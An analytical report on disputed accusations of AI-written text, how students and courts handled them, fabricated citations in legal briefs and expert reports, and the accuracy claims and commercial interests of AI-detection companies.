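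Schmidt reprinted the letter in which O'Keefe acknowledged to colleagues that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but wrote that there was still "a significant question-mark over the novel". Schmidt also refers to two other detectors that did not flag the book, but this is only weak evidence in Mertens's favour because some detectors miss text that others catch. Mertens denies using AI and told The Bookseller that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself (*Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, 2026).

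Two publishers made opposite decisions about Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, after critics alleged that AI had written much of it. The Haitian-Canadian novelist, whose book had already won a major French prize, denies this (Nwafor, *I didn't use AI to write my novel*, 2026). His Quebec publisher kept the book on sale (Entangled Text, *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid*, 2026). A month later, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026) reported that his German publisher had cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI. Orélien has admitted plagiarising passages in a short story and an opinion piece more than a decade ago, which is a reason to be careful about taking his word but isn't evidence that he used AI.

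The writer Vauhini Vara made a similar accusation against Simbarashe Kundizeza, whose story "The Blue Fighter" won the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing. Bender sees this as part of a wider pattern of demanding impossible proof from Black authors. We can't tell from the known cases how common that is. To find out, a researcher would need to know whose manuscripts publishers scan and what they do with each result.

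None of these four accusations has been proved or disproved. In two of the cases, an agent withdrew because of doubt alone, and the writers' drafts did not remove that doubt.

### Students' cases and due process

Accused students have had more opportunities than these authors to challenge decisions, and the resulting rulings show what went wrong. These rulings don't bind publishers or conferences, but they are useful evidence about how to handle an accusation fairly.

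#### Newby and Yang

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, received a zero for a history essay at Adelphi University in New York in 2024. The detection service Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Newsday.

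In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gave four main reasons:

- Newby's professor had later emailed him, expressing surprise that the university had not made its own decision and suggesting he restate that AI hadn't written the essay. Marber held that this undermined the accusation.
- The university had not given Newby the adviser that its own code promised.
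- It had ignored the two detector results he submitted.
- The official who issued the finding also handled the appeal.

Justice Marber did not find that Newby had written his paper without AI, though CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had. The ruling endorsed Newby's right to have the university consider the two detectors that favoured him, but it did not endorse the detectors themselves.

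The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for using AI in an exam that prohibited it. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*.

Yang had months of notice, submitted a 35-page reply and had an advocate at a hearing where both sides questioned witnesses. The panel concluded that he had more likely than not used AI. It accepted the graders' judgement that the answers looked AI-written, and it also cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence.

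Yang objected that the university had admitted an AI-probability score as evidence and that it had given him a link to some AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court was satisfied that he had been able to present and challenge evidence. A federal court had already dismissed a separate claim that the university violated his right to due process.

The evidence against Yang is still open to question because nobody measured how often those graders mistake human answers for AI ones, and a nervous or careless student can also give poor citations and inconsistent answers. The court decided only that the panel had enough evidence to reach its conclusion.

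By June 2026, GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) listed one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases. No court had ruled that using a detector was itself unlawful. The decisions depended on whether the accused had a fair process.

#### Complaints in England and Wales

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework and the university called the student to an oral examination. The student did badly and received a zero. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had not shared its evidence beforehand or asked the student how they had done the work. The university had also not properly considered the student's point that they had used Grammarly, a writing assistant,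 believing this was allowed. The delay between submission and the examination could also explain some of the poor answers.

Another student, who has autism, gave a university details of their planning and notes but still received a zero. The university's panel had also compared the essay with the student's other work, according to OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that the student was cleared on reconsideration. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work. A second flag could mean that the detector keeps making the same mistake about one person's style, though a university might take it as confirmation of the first.

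In a third case, the OIA accepted a finding that a student had received too much help from another person. It did not accept the finding on AI, because the university had not shown what evidence led to it. Auditors should likewise decide each charge separately, even when one is well supported.

### What a fair procedure needs

Suppose a client's contract bans AI drafting but allows AI copy-editing, and a detector flags much of the rural schools report. OIA's *Casework note* gives principles for universities that the client could adapt:

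1. Tell the consulting firm in writing which rule it may have broken and which passages raised the suspicion.
2. Share all the evidence before any meeting, including the detector's name, version and settings, and the results for passages it did not flag.
3. Ask the authors how they worked, and give them time to provide drafts, notes, version history and records of any permitted AI use.
4. Have a person weigh this evidence against the detector result, bearing in mind the limits of the software and possible bias against non-native speakers and disabled writers.
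5. Give reasons for the decision and the penalty, and let someone who was not involved hear an appeal.

In the fourth step, a person must do more than approve the software's result. At ICML, a person looked at each flagged review. The NeurIPS chairs considered declarations and submission patterns but don't describe anyone reading each rejected paper to look for an innocent explanation.

Even a detailed provenance record may not establish whether a person wrote the text. Eleven drafts show that a text changed over time, but the author could have pasted in machine-written passages at any stage. A continuous editing history is better evidence because it shows whether a paragraph was added all at once or typed sentence by sentence. An author could fake gradual writing by retyping a chatbot's answer, though that takes more effort than pasting and is harder to do convincingly over a long document.

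Asking authors about their work can also help. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks some authors simple questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol means or which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 describes this in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). Failing to answer counts against an author whether or not AI wrote the text. But the questions test understanding, so a researcher who did all the work and then had AI write it up would probably pass. They are better suited to enforcing a rule that authors must understand and take responsibility for their papers than a rule about who wrote the text.

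### Who should have to prove what

The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, not the student. The NeurIPS chairs reversed this for the 123 borderline papers, whose authors had to prove they had complied or face rejection.

The chairs defended this by arguing that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of closer investigation. They couldn't distinguish authors who had used AI carefully from those who had broken the rule by reading the text alone, so they wanted authors who use AI extensively to keep records. This argument has some merit, because saving drafts takes an author very little effort, while a reviewer may spend hours trying to reconstruct how a paper was written. A rejected author can also submit the paper elsewhere, so the penalty is milder than expulsion.

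But the argument applies to people who used AI extensively, and whether an author did so is part of what the chairs were trying to establish. An author who used none, or only had a chatbot fix the grammar, may have had no reason to expect to need a record. Reversing the burden of proof also makes authors responsible for correcting the detector's mistakes, though they are the people least able to do so. Authors whose papers were among the 178 rejected outright had no ordinary chance to reply, although some might have had a complete editing history.

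A fairer arrangement would keep the burden of proof on the accuser but require authors to save certain records, as long as they are told before they start. After a strong detector result, the institution could then require an author to produce those records. If they support the author's account, the accuser would need better evidence to continue. If the author has kept nothing, the institution could penalise the failure to keep records without claiming to have proved that AI wrote the text. The NeurIPS chairs expect such records to become standard in future years.

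More serious penalties should require stronger evidence. A detector flag is enough to justify asking a question or having someone read a paper more closely. Before a paper is rejected, its author should have a chance to reply, and ending someone's career or degree should require evidence that would be convincing without the score. The client in the rural schools example could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring version history in the contract. If the firm then refused to hand it over, the client could prove the breach without a detector.

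## Auditing court filings and expert reports

Judges can order a lawyer to explain how a false citation got into a document, and can penalise a lawyer who lies about it. The client in the rural schools example would have to write this kind of power into a contract. The judges' power is one reason outside checking works better on court filings than on most other professional documents.

Legal citations are also easy to look up. "107 Wn.2d 127", for example, refers to the case that begins on page 127 of volume 107 of the second series of Washington Reports. If a different case begins there, the citation is wrong. Legal databases hold the full text of most published decisions, so a checker can search for a quotation word for word. They cover unpublished decisions less completely, so a failed search for one of those is weaker evidence of an error.

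The opposing side has a strong motive to do this work, because a false citation can discredit an argument and the lawyer who made it. Kim (2026), a Dechert lawyer writing for other corporate defense lawyers, calls AI errors an opportunity and advises checking every citation in every brief the plaintiff files. The side that filed the false citations may even have to pay for the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. But a tenant without a lawyer may have neither the time nor the database access to check a landlord's brief, which leaves only the judge to notice an invented case.

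In US federal civil cases, the judge's power comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge who doubts this can issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. State supreme courts can also suspend lawyers. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended a lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about citing four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

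### From a suspicious citation to a ruling

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written. A copy from the lawyer who cited a case therefore doesn't prove that the case exists, and a checker should get the decision from the court or an independent database. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

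In *Ledoux v. Outliers, Inc* (2026), in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, army nurse Joann LeDoux sued the makers of a supplement that she said contained amphetamines and had made her fail a military drug test. The defence lawyers found suspicious citations in at least five of her lawyer's filings and listed many of them in tables. The court checked every quotation in one table against the transcripts and reports cited, and found that none appeared in those sources. Judge Tiffany Cartwright issued an order to show cause on 4 February 2026.

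LeDoux's lawyer cited *Berg v. Chevrolet Motor Div.*, a case that does not exist, and misquoted a statute's definition of "manufacturer". She also attributed more than a dozen invented quotations to expert reports and testimony. Software that looks up published cases would have missed those quotations, because the reports and testimony were in the case file, which the defence lawyers had.

Her corrections also needed checking. In one motion, she had quoted an expert as saying that supplements were uniquely prone to "post-production degradation of stimulant compounds". She replaced this with the expert's genuine remark that amphetamines degrade over time, which is a different claim.

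Cartwright ordered the lawyer to submit a sworn declaration listing every false citation, explaining how the citations had been found or generated, and naming any AI program she had used. A week later the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al*. She eventually conceded that two AI tools had generated the false citations.

The ruling on sanctions came in July, more than five months after the order. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that Cartwright imposed a $3,000 sanction and required the lawyer to certify, in every later filing in the case, that she had independently verified all the citations. Cartwright noted that the lawyer had done little about the errors when the defence first raised them, and that one "corrected" filing still contained some of them.

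Checking only whether cited authorities exist can miss a lot, as one divorce appeal shows. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the Nebraska Supreme Court listed 20 problematic authorities from a single brief. The table groups them by the court's description of each and counts how many came with an invented quotation.

| Type of authority | Number | With an invented quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious case | 4 | 3 |
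| Incorrect citation | 6 | 4 |
| Real case, statute or court rule | 10 | 8 |

A program that checked only whether each authority existed would have passed the ten real ones. Searching for the quotations would have exposed 15 of the 20 authorities. Two of the real cases would have passed both checks, and someone had to read them to find that they did not support what the brief cited them for.

A search for a false citation can also find it in a ruling where the court condemns it. Westlaw, a major legal database, warns at the top of the *LeDoux* order that the order contains invalid citations, and has removed any links to them. A checker should therefore open the cited decision itself.

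### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database includes decisions from courts and tribunals around the world. Charlotin is a French lawyer and data scientist who has also developed a citation checker based on the database. A decision qualifies if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call.

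Each entry records the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of error, the outcome and any financial penalty. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. It is useful to separate citing cases that do not exist from citing cases for claims they do not support, but the numbers depend on the counting method. The same entry's description mentions "at least six" non-existent decisions.

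Some entries do not concern a false citation, or even a known decision. In one, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for a request accompanied by a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT. An early entry from Manchester relies on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether there was a formal decision.

The database listed 712 cases in late December 2025, 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people without lawyers, 587 involved lawyers, and the rest involved experts, judges and others. Most US entries therefore don't concern professionals, and many don't record a punishment. Vaquill AI found that Charlotin had marked only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries as leading to a professional sanction.

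People without lawyers can't easily use the databases that lawyers pay for, and nobody knows how many of their filings AI helped to write or whether judges check those filings more closely. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they are more careless than lawyers.

#### Why the count grew

The total in Charlotin's database is cumulative, so it would keep rising even if misuse were falling. It tripled in less than ten months, but the rate of new entries stayed at roughly 35 to 40 a week. Charlotin added about 740 cases between late December and mid-May and about 730 between then and October. Counts by decision date show clearer growth. Vaquill AI counted 207 US decisions involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

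Several things can change the number of new entries in a year:

new entries = F × m × d × r

Here F is the number of filings, m is the share that contain AI-generated errors, d is the share of those errors that somebody catches, and r is the share of caught errors that lead to a decision in the database. Suppose F and m stay the same, but d rises from 10% to 20% because opponents learn to check citations, and r rises from 40% to 60% because readers send Charlotin more cases. The number of new entries would triple without any increase in misuse.

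Misuse has probably increased too, because more lawyers now use AI, but the database can't show by how much. A researcher could find out by drawing the same number of briefs at random from each year, including years before ChatGPT, and checking every citation.

Charlotin says the database does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and false citations that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them. It also leaves out filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked the result properly, so researchers can't use it to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted work.

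### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

According to Vaquill AI's figures, the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US lawyer entries (79%). The evidence for "Implied" can be weak. Charlotin used that label for a Western Australian appeal in which the court suggested only that a self-represented man might have had some help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. The authorities the man cited were fictitious, but the court did not establish where they came from.

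The Nebraska Supreme Court faced the same uncertainty about AI's role in *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. She admitted that she had not checked them well enough and could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section of the brief. The court removed the citations and the related arguments and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not decide whether AI was responsible.

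Axis Intelligence, which runs a separate tracker of AI failures, nevertheless listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Its own rules exclude rulings that don't establish where the false citations came from. The entry drew on a real source and accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but the source did not support the classification. Newswire.nz, a news service, spotted the discrepancy but could not determine whether software or an editor had made the mistake.

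A denial isn't strong evidence either. LeDoux's lawyer later reversed hers. The lawyer in *Prososki* also denied using AI, and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. Divorce.law reports that he later admitted in an affidavit to using an AI tool. These reversals don't show that the lawyer in *State v. Smith* was lying. Later documents seldom confirm a true denial, so the denials that get resolved are mostly the false ones.

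A lawyer who sincerely denies using AI can also be wrong. Some legal research services now include AI tools, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. A lawyer who copied a case from one of these tools, or from a colleague's brief, might not think of that as using generative AI. The denial in *State v. Smith*, as quoted, covers only the writing, not whether AI helped with the research.

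Courts can mostly avoid this problem because their rules don't depend on whether AI was used. The justices in *Prososki* held that existing rules covered fictitious authority whether or not AI had produced it. They struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. Cartwright's court had no formal rule against using AI, and she based her order on the lawyer's apparent failure to check.

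### False citations in expert reports

Expert witnesses often cite scientific articles, which are harder to check than cases because no single database covers them. In one *LeDoux* report, James Kababick cited a 2022 article on distinguishing drug isomers, by Bynum and others in *Forensic Chemistry*. The real article has a similar but longer title. Kranenburg and others published it in 2019 in *Forensic Science International*, and Bynum was not an author. Sakai and colleagues would count this reference as false because several key details are wrong. İlter might call it a metadata error because it still identifies one article. The defence listed ten such citations in the report.

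Another of LeDoux's experts, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same errors. Two people working separately are very unlikely to make identical mistakes, so this was good evidence that the references had a common origin, whether or not AI was involved. Cartwright suggested that the lawyer might have been involved enough in the drafting to threaten the experts' independence. The lawyer later conceded that she had helped prepare the reports.

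On 18 August 2026, a federal court excluded an expert whose report contained several hallucinated citations (NWSidebar, *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, 2026). Without that expert, the plaintiff, LeDoux, did not have enough evidence to go to trial, and the court permanently dismissed her claims. Her lawyer was fined $3,000.

The court used the language of an earlier decision, *Kohls v. Ellison*, when it ruled that the false citations had destroyed the expert's credibility. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes the earlier case. The plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to harm political candidates or sway elections, and the state's attorney general defended it with expert evidence. One of his experts, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, used GPT-4o while preparing a declaration that cited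 two non-existent articles. The *Kohls* court excluded the declaration in January 2025.

#### Exclusion or weight

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If that side fails to show this, the judge excludes the opinion from the jury. If the faults are less serious, the jury hears both the opinion and the criticism and decides how much weight to give the opinion.

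In a dispute over contaminated blood-pressure drugs, an expert named Sawyer cited non-existent sources on NDMA, the contaminant. Unlike the courts in *Kohls* and *LeDoux*, the special master, retired appeals judge Thomas Vanaskie, allowed the testimony in September 2025 because he considered Sawyer's method otherwise reliable. He thought the false citations might justify an award of costs, and that the defence could question Sawyer about them at trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reproduces the ruling and both sides' arguments.

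The plaintiff's lawyers argued that Sawyer had made ten citation mistakes, mostly in a two-page summary of background facts, and that his analysis did not depend on them. The defence replied that he had taken wording directly from the fake sources and used them as a basis for his opinion on causation. He had also testified that several of the articles were real, including one he said he had reviewed, although his report gave its date as 2027, then two years in the future. He admitted that the citations were false only after repeated questioning. The trial judge had already ruled for the defendants on other grounds, so she did not resolve the dispute over the citations.

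The defence may also have overstated how many sources were invented. It referred to "10 fake sources", but the plaintiff's lawyers said one of the disputed footnotes was a broken link to a real announcement by the US Food and Drug Administration, and another cited the right studies but mixed up their details. If so, the defence's list probably included real sources, as GPTZero's count of KPMG's "hallucinations" did. Court documents also contain ordinary clerical errors, such as the date above Cartwright's signature on her order of February 2026, which gives the year as 2025.

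Appeals courts disagree about when a weak factual basis should exclude an expert. According to the question put to the Supreme Court in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce), two regional appeals courts always treat such challenges as a matter of how much weight the testimony deserves. Five others, including those that cover Minnesota and Washington state, require the judge to find a sufficient basis before admitting it. The Supreme Court declined the case on 26 May 2026, leaving the disagreement in place. *Kohls* and *LeDoux* both came from the stricter group, but two rulings are too few to show that the stricter rule decided the outcome.

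A sensible test is whether the conclusion is still supported without the false source. Suppose a school district offers the rural schools report as expert evidence in a lawsuit, and the expert calculates the district's losses by multiplying the 12 percent rise in attendance by its funding per pupil. If the invented article is the only basis for the 12 percent, the calculation has no support and the judge should exclude it. If the article is cited only for the history of school attendance laws, cross-examination should be enough. Besides counting the false references, an auditor can help by marking which conclusions depend on each one.

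That test is less useful if an expert swears to having read a paper that does not exist, because the judge then has reason to doubt the expert's whole account of how they reached the opinion, including the parts with sound footnotes. This was the defence's best argument against Sawyer, and its strength did not depend on the number of false references.

### AI-text detector scores as evidence

The courts in *LeDoux* and *Prososki* could establish the errors by comparing citations with their sources, so neither needed an AI-text detector. The student cases in the previous section involved detector scores, but those judges were reviewing how universities had treated the students, not deciding whether a jury should hear such a score.

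In a US federal court, a party offering a score through an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702. Judges applying the rule often use questions from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They ask whether anyone has tested the method and published the results, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. Some state courts focus on whether specialists accept the method.

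The leading detectors have low measured error rates on essays and articles, but a judge would need to know how often they flag human-written briefs, which are full of quotations, citations and standard phrases. Courts hold plenty of briefs that could be used to test this. If an expert ran a detector on 3,000 briefs that different lawyers had filed before 2020 and it flagged none, the false positive rate for similar briefs would probably be below about 0.1%. The expert would also have to report the detector's version and settings and let the other side repeat the test.

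Even an accurate AI-detection score would often be irrelevant, because a lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief and then checks every fact, citation and quotation may have complied fully with Rule 11. The score would matter more if a judge had banned AI drafting or a lawyer had sworn that no AI was used. In *State v. Smith*, a reliable detector might have tested the lawyer's claim about who wrote the passage, but it could not have shown where the two fictitious cases came from.

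## The commercial interests of detection companies

Several of the best-known outside auditors sell software that checks citations or detects AI-written text, so unlike judges, they gain from finding false citations.

GPTZero publishes its investigations and advertising on the same pages. In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui (2025) list the Deloitte citations they judged false, advertise the accuracy of GPTZero's checker, and link to the sales team. They also claim that the checker would have saved Deloitte about $5,000 per citation. They got this figure by dividing the firm's A$98,000 refund by the number of citations they considered fabricated, although nothing suggests that Deloitte calculated the refund that way.

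When arXiv announced its one-year ban for unchecked AI content in May 2026, GPTZero (2026) claimed "a major role" in motivating the decision. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the rule, does not mention GPTZero in any of the passages the company quotes.

Pangram sells a detector that other people use to make accusations. The NeurIPS chairs rejected papers partly on its scores, and Indicator reports that people have cited its verdicts on prize-winning fiction, newspaper columns and the Pope's tweets. The company reportedly raised $10 million in seed funding. *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations* (Akinode, 2025) describes a study by Pangram, Microsoft and University of Maryland researchers. The study examined 186,000 newspaper articles and identified 219 pieces containing AI text on the opinion pages of three leading American newspapers.

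Charlotin uses his database of court decisions to advertise PelAIkan, the reference checker he developed from it. He points visitors to sample reports attached to some entries and invites them to ask for a demonstration.

| | Gain from a finding | Gain from a large number | Gain from a low published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Press coverage, and a demonstration of its checker | More firms worry about their own reports | Buyers trust the software to catch mistakes |
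| Pangram | Publicity when an institution acts on a flag | More institutions decide to screen everything | Customers feel safe using scores against people |
| Charlotin | A new entry, sometimes with a sample report | More attention for the database and its advertisement | Helps to sell PelAIkan, but the entries rest on court decisions |

These interests can also give companies a reason to avoid false accusations. A company whose detector wrongly flags a well-known author's work as AI-generated may lose customers. Emi (2025) explains in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that Pangram penalises false positives more heavily than misses during training.

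A consultant who runs a citation checker on a draft loses a minute to each false alarm, but a missed fabrication could cost the firm its fee. It therefore makes sense for GPTZero to sell a checker that flags too much. When GPTZero uses the same software to investigate other people's work, its staff have to remove the false alarms, but the company benefits from a high count of fabrications. The staff seem to check carefully, as Shmatko and colleagues spent nearly an hour arguing about one Deloitte citation before they decided to list it.

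### The dispute over the Chicago benchmark

Jabarian told the Chicago Booth Review (*Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*) that he and Imas tested AI-text detectors because "everyone is claiming to be the best in town". They ranked Pangram first. The University of Chicago and a Google research programme funded the study, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest.

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong output from its software, which returns several scores for each document. They used `average_generated_prob`, which GPTZero describes as the average AI probability of the document's sentences. The company says they should have classified whole documents using `class_probabilities`, which gives separate probabilities that the document is human, AI or mixed. It also says they never contacted the company about this.

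GPTZero is right about which field Jabarian and Imas used, since they name it in an appendix. The objection is also relevant to their finding that only Pangram could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives and still catch nearly all the AI text. With that field, GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing, so they recorded it as missing 100% of AI text. If the other field had produced fewer than ten false positives, GPTZero would have met the cap.

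GPTZero then ran its detector on the same passages and published a new ranking with itself in first place. The table compares GPTZero's figures with the Chicago results at a cut-off of 0.5, calculated from the published error rates.

| | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 1,992) | AI passages missed (of 7,968) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, Chicago study | 14 | About 109 | 98.8% |
| Pangram, Chicago study | 0 | About 153 | 98.5% |
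| GPTZero, its own rerun | 1 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Pangram, GPTZero's rerun | 1 | 85 | 99.1% |

Even with the disputed field, GPTZero made slightly fewer mistakes overall than Pangram at this cut-off. Pangram came first in the Chicago study because it did better when each detector used its best cut-off, and because it almost never flagged a human passage. Someone who cares most about avoiding false accusations would still have chosen Pangram.

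The rerun can't show how much the choice of field mattered, because GPTZero also changed its software, testing a model from December 2025. For its competitors, it seems to have reused the outputs that Jabarian and Imas had collected months earlier. GPTZero's figures for Originality.ai exactly match the Chicago results at a cut-off of 0.5, with 0.11% of human passages flagged and 18.7% of AI passages missed. Pangram may also have improved by December. A smaller problem is that GPTZero notes it had Originality.ai results for only 6,879 of the 9,960 passages, but the error counts and percentages in its table imply about 9,100.

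GPTZero also chose how to convert each detector's labels into "human" or "AI". It counted its own labels "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as AI, so an entirely AI-written passage counted as detected even if GPTZero had labeled it human text with light AI edits. It similarly counted Pangram's label "possibly AI" as AI.

GPTZero offers a table of the individual predictions, so anyone can recount the errors. But nobody outside the company can repeat the original test, because GPTZero's service always runs the latest version. GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?* recommends the document-level fields, but the company last updated that page on 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the study appeared, so readers can't tell from it what advice was available when Jabarian and Imas ran their test. If Jabarian and Imas kept GPTZero's full replies, they could settle the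 matter by recalculating the results with the other field.

Epoch AI avoided the problem in its 2026 test by using each company's own verdict at the default setting. Its results for Pangram and GPTZero were too close to say that either is better.

#### How the companies advertise the results

Akinode quotes the Chicago study's statement that Pangram "dominates the other detectors across all thresholds", but in the study that sentence is only about false positives. At a cut-off of 0.5, GPTZero missed less AI text than Pangram for three of the four language models. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* makes what İlter would class as a metadata error by crediting the study to "Brian Jabarian and Alex Emi", which gives Imas the surname of Pangram's Bradley Emi.

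GPTZero's advertising has similar faults. *GPTZero vs Pangram* (Napier, November 2026) compares the two companies' latest detectors on eleven measures that GPTZero selected. Napier writes that GPTZero scored higher on all eleven, but the table shows the two detectors tied at 100% on three. One tie is on the Chicago passages, which are now too easy to reveal a difference between the two detectors.

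The companies' results also conflict on text that has been through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed 26% to 77% of the rewritten passages, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. In GPTZero's own test of such tools, GPTZero caught 92% of the text and Pangram 3.2 caught 68%. The tests used different versions of the detectors and probably different humanizers, so both sets of figures could be correct.

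Published false positive rates for GPTZero vary even more:

| Who measured it | Version or date | GPTZero's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram (Emi) | March 2025 | 2.01% |
| Jabarian and Imas | August 2025 | 0.71% |
| GPTZero, on the Chicago passages | December 2025 model | 0.05% |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 version | 0 of 495 |
| GPTZero (Napier) | November 2026 model | Below 0.03% |

The highest of these figures came from a competitor and the lowest non-zero ones from GPTZero. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, since the detector has probably improved and the testers used different texts. Emi's comparison with Turnitin has a related weakness, because it relies on each company's own figure and the two companies did not test the same essays. Pangram measured a rate of 0.004% for student essays and Turnitin reports 0.51%, from which Emi concludes that a university with 100,000 papers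 a year would get 4 false flags from Pangram and about 500 from Turnitin.

### The US case against Workado

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged the accuracy claims of Workado, a detection company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado advertised its detector as 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind it. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it for free. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text but promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

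The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI writing.

The FTC confused these measures in its press release, which gave 53% as the detector's accuracy and quoted an official who said it "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human texts. If both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly classified 95.8% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2) and wrongly flagged only about 4%. The case against Workado was strong without this mistake, since 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

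The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The company must keep:

- the data it used for testing
- a record of how it kept test texts separate from training texts
- its reasons for thinking that the test suits the way customers will use the product
- any results that contradict its claims

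The order lasts 20 years. It imposes no fine, but each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Workado doesn't have to show this evidence to the public. When the FTC first proposed the order, its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) said the company would have to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, though its definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement". EPIC (2025), a privacy group, praised the FTC's action. According to the FTC's reply, EPIC also asked for independent testing of the detector, which the FTC declined to require. The FTC turned down a similar request from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

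The order applies only to Workado, but any detector's accuracy depends on the texts in the test. Pangram advertises an accuracy of 99.98%, but Indicator got it to label 86% of 588 AI-written samples as human by making the text rhyme or repeat itself. Pangram's figure is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when a writer is trying to avoid detection. The result doesn't refute the figure, because Indicator designed those samples to defeat the detector and was fairly impressed by how well Pangram resisted other attacks.

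### Other parties with something to sell

Workado profited both from detecting AI-generated writing and from helping users avoid detection. It warned on its website that professors and search engines might penalise writing that seemed AI-generated, then offered a paraphrasing tool to fix it. It later advertised a version of the tool as able to produce "undetectable AI content".

Companies that sell humanizers profit when customers fear detectors, and a published attack on a detector also advertises tools that can beat it. The attack may be accurate, but a seller can test hundreds of passages and publish only the three that fooled the detector, so readers need to know how many attempts failed. The same caution applies to articles about false accusations from companies that sell AI writing software, such as Entangled Text.

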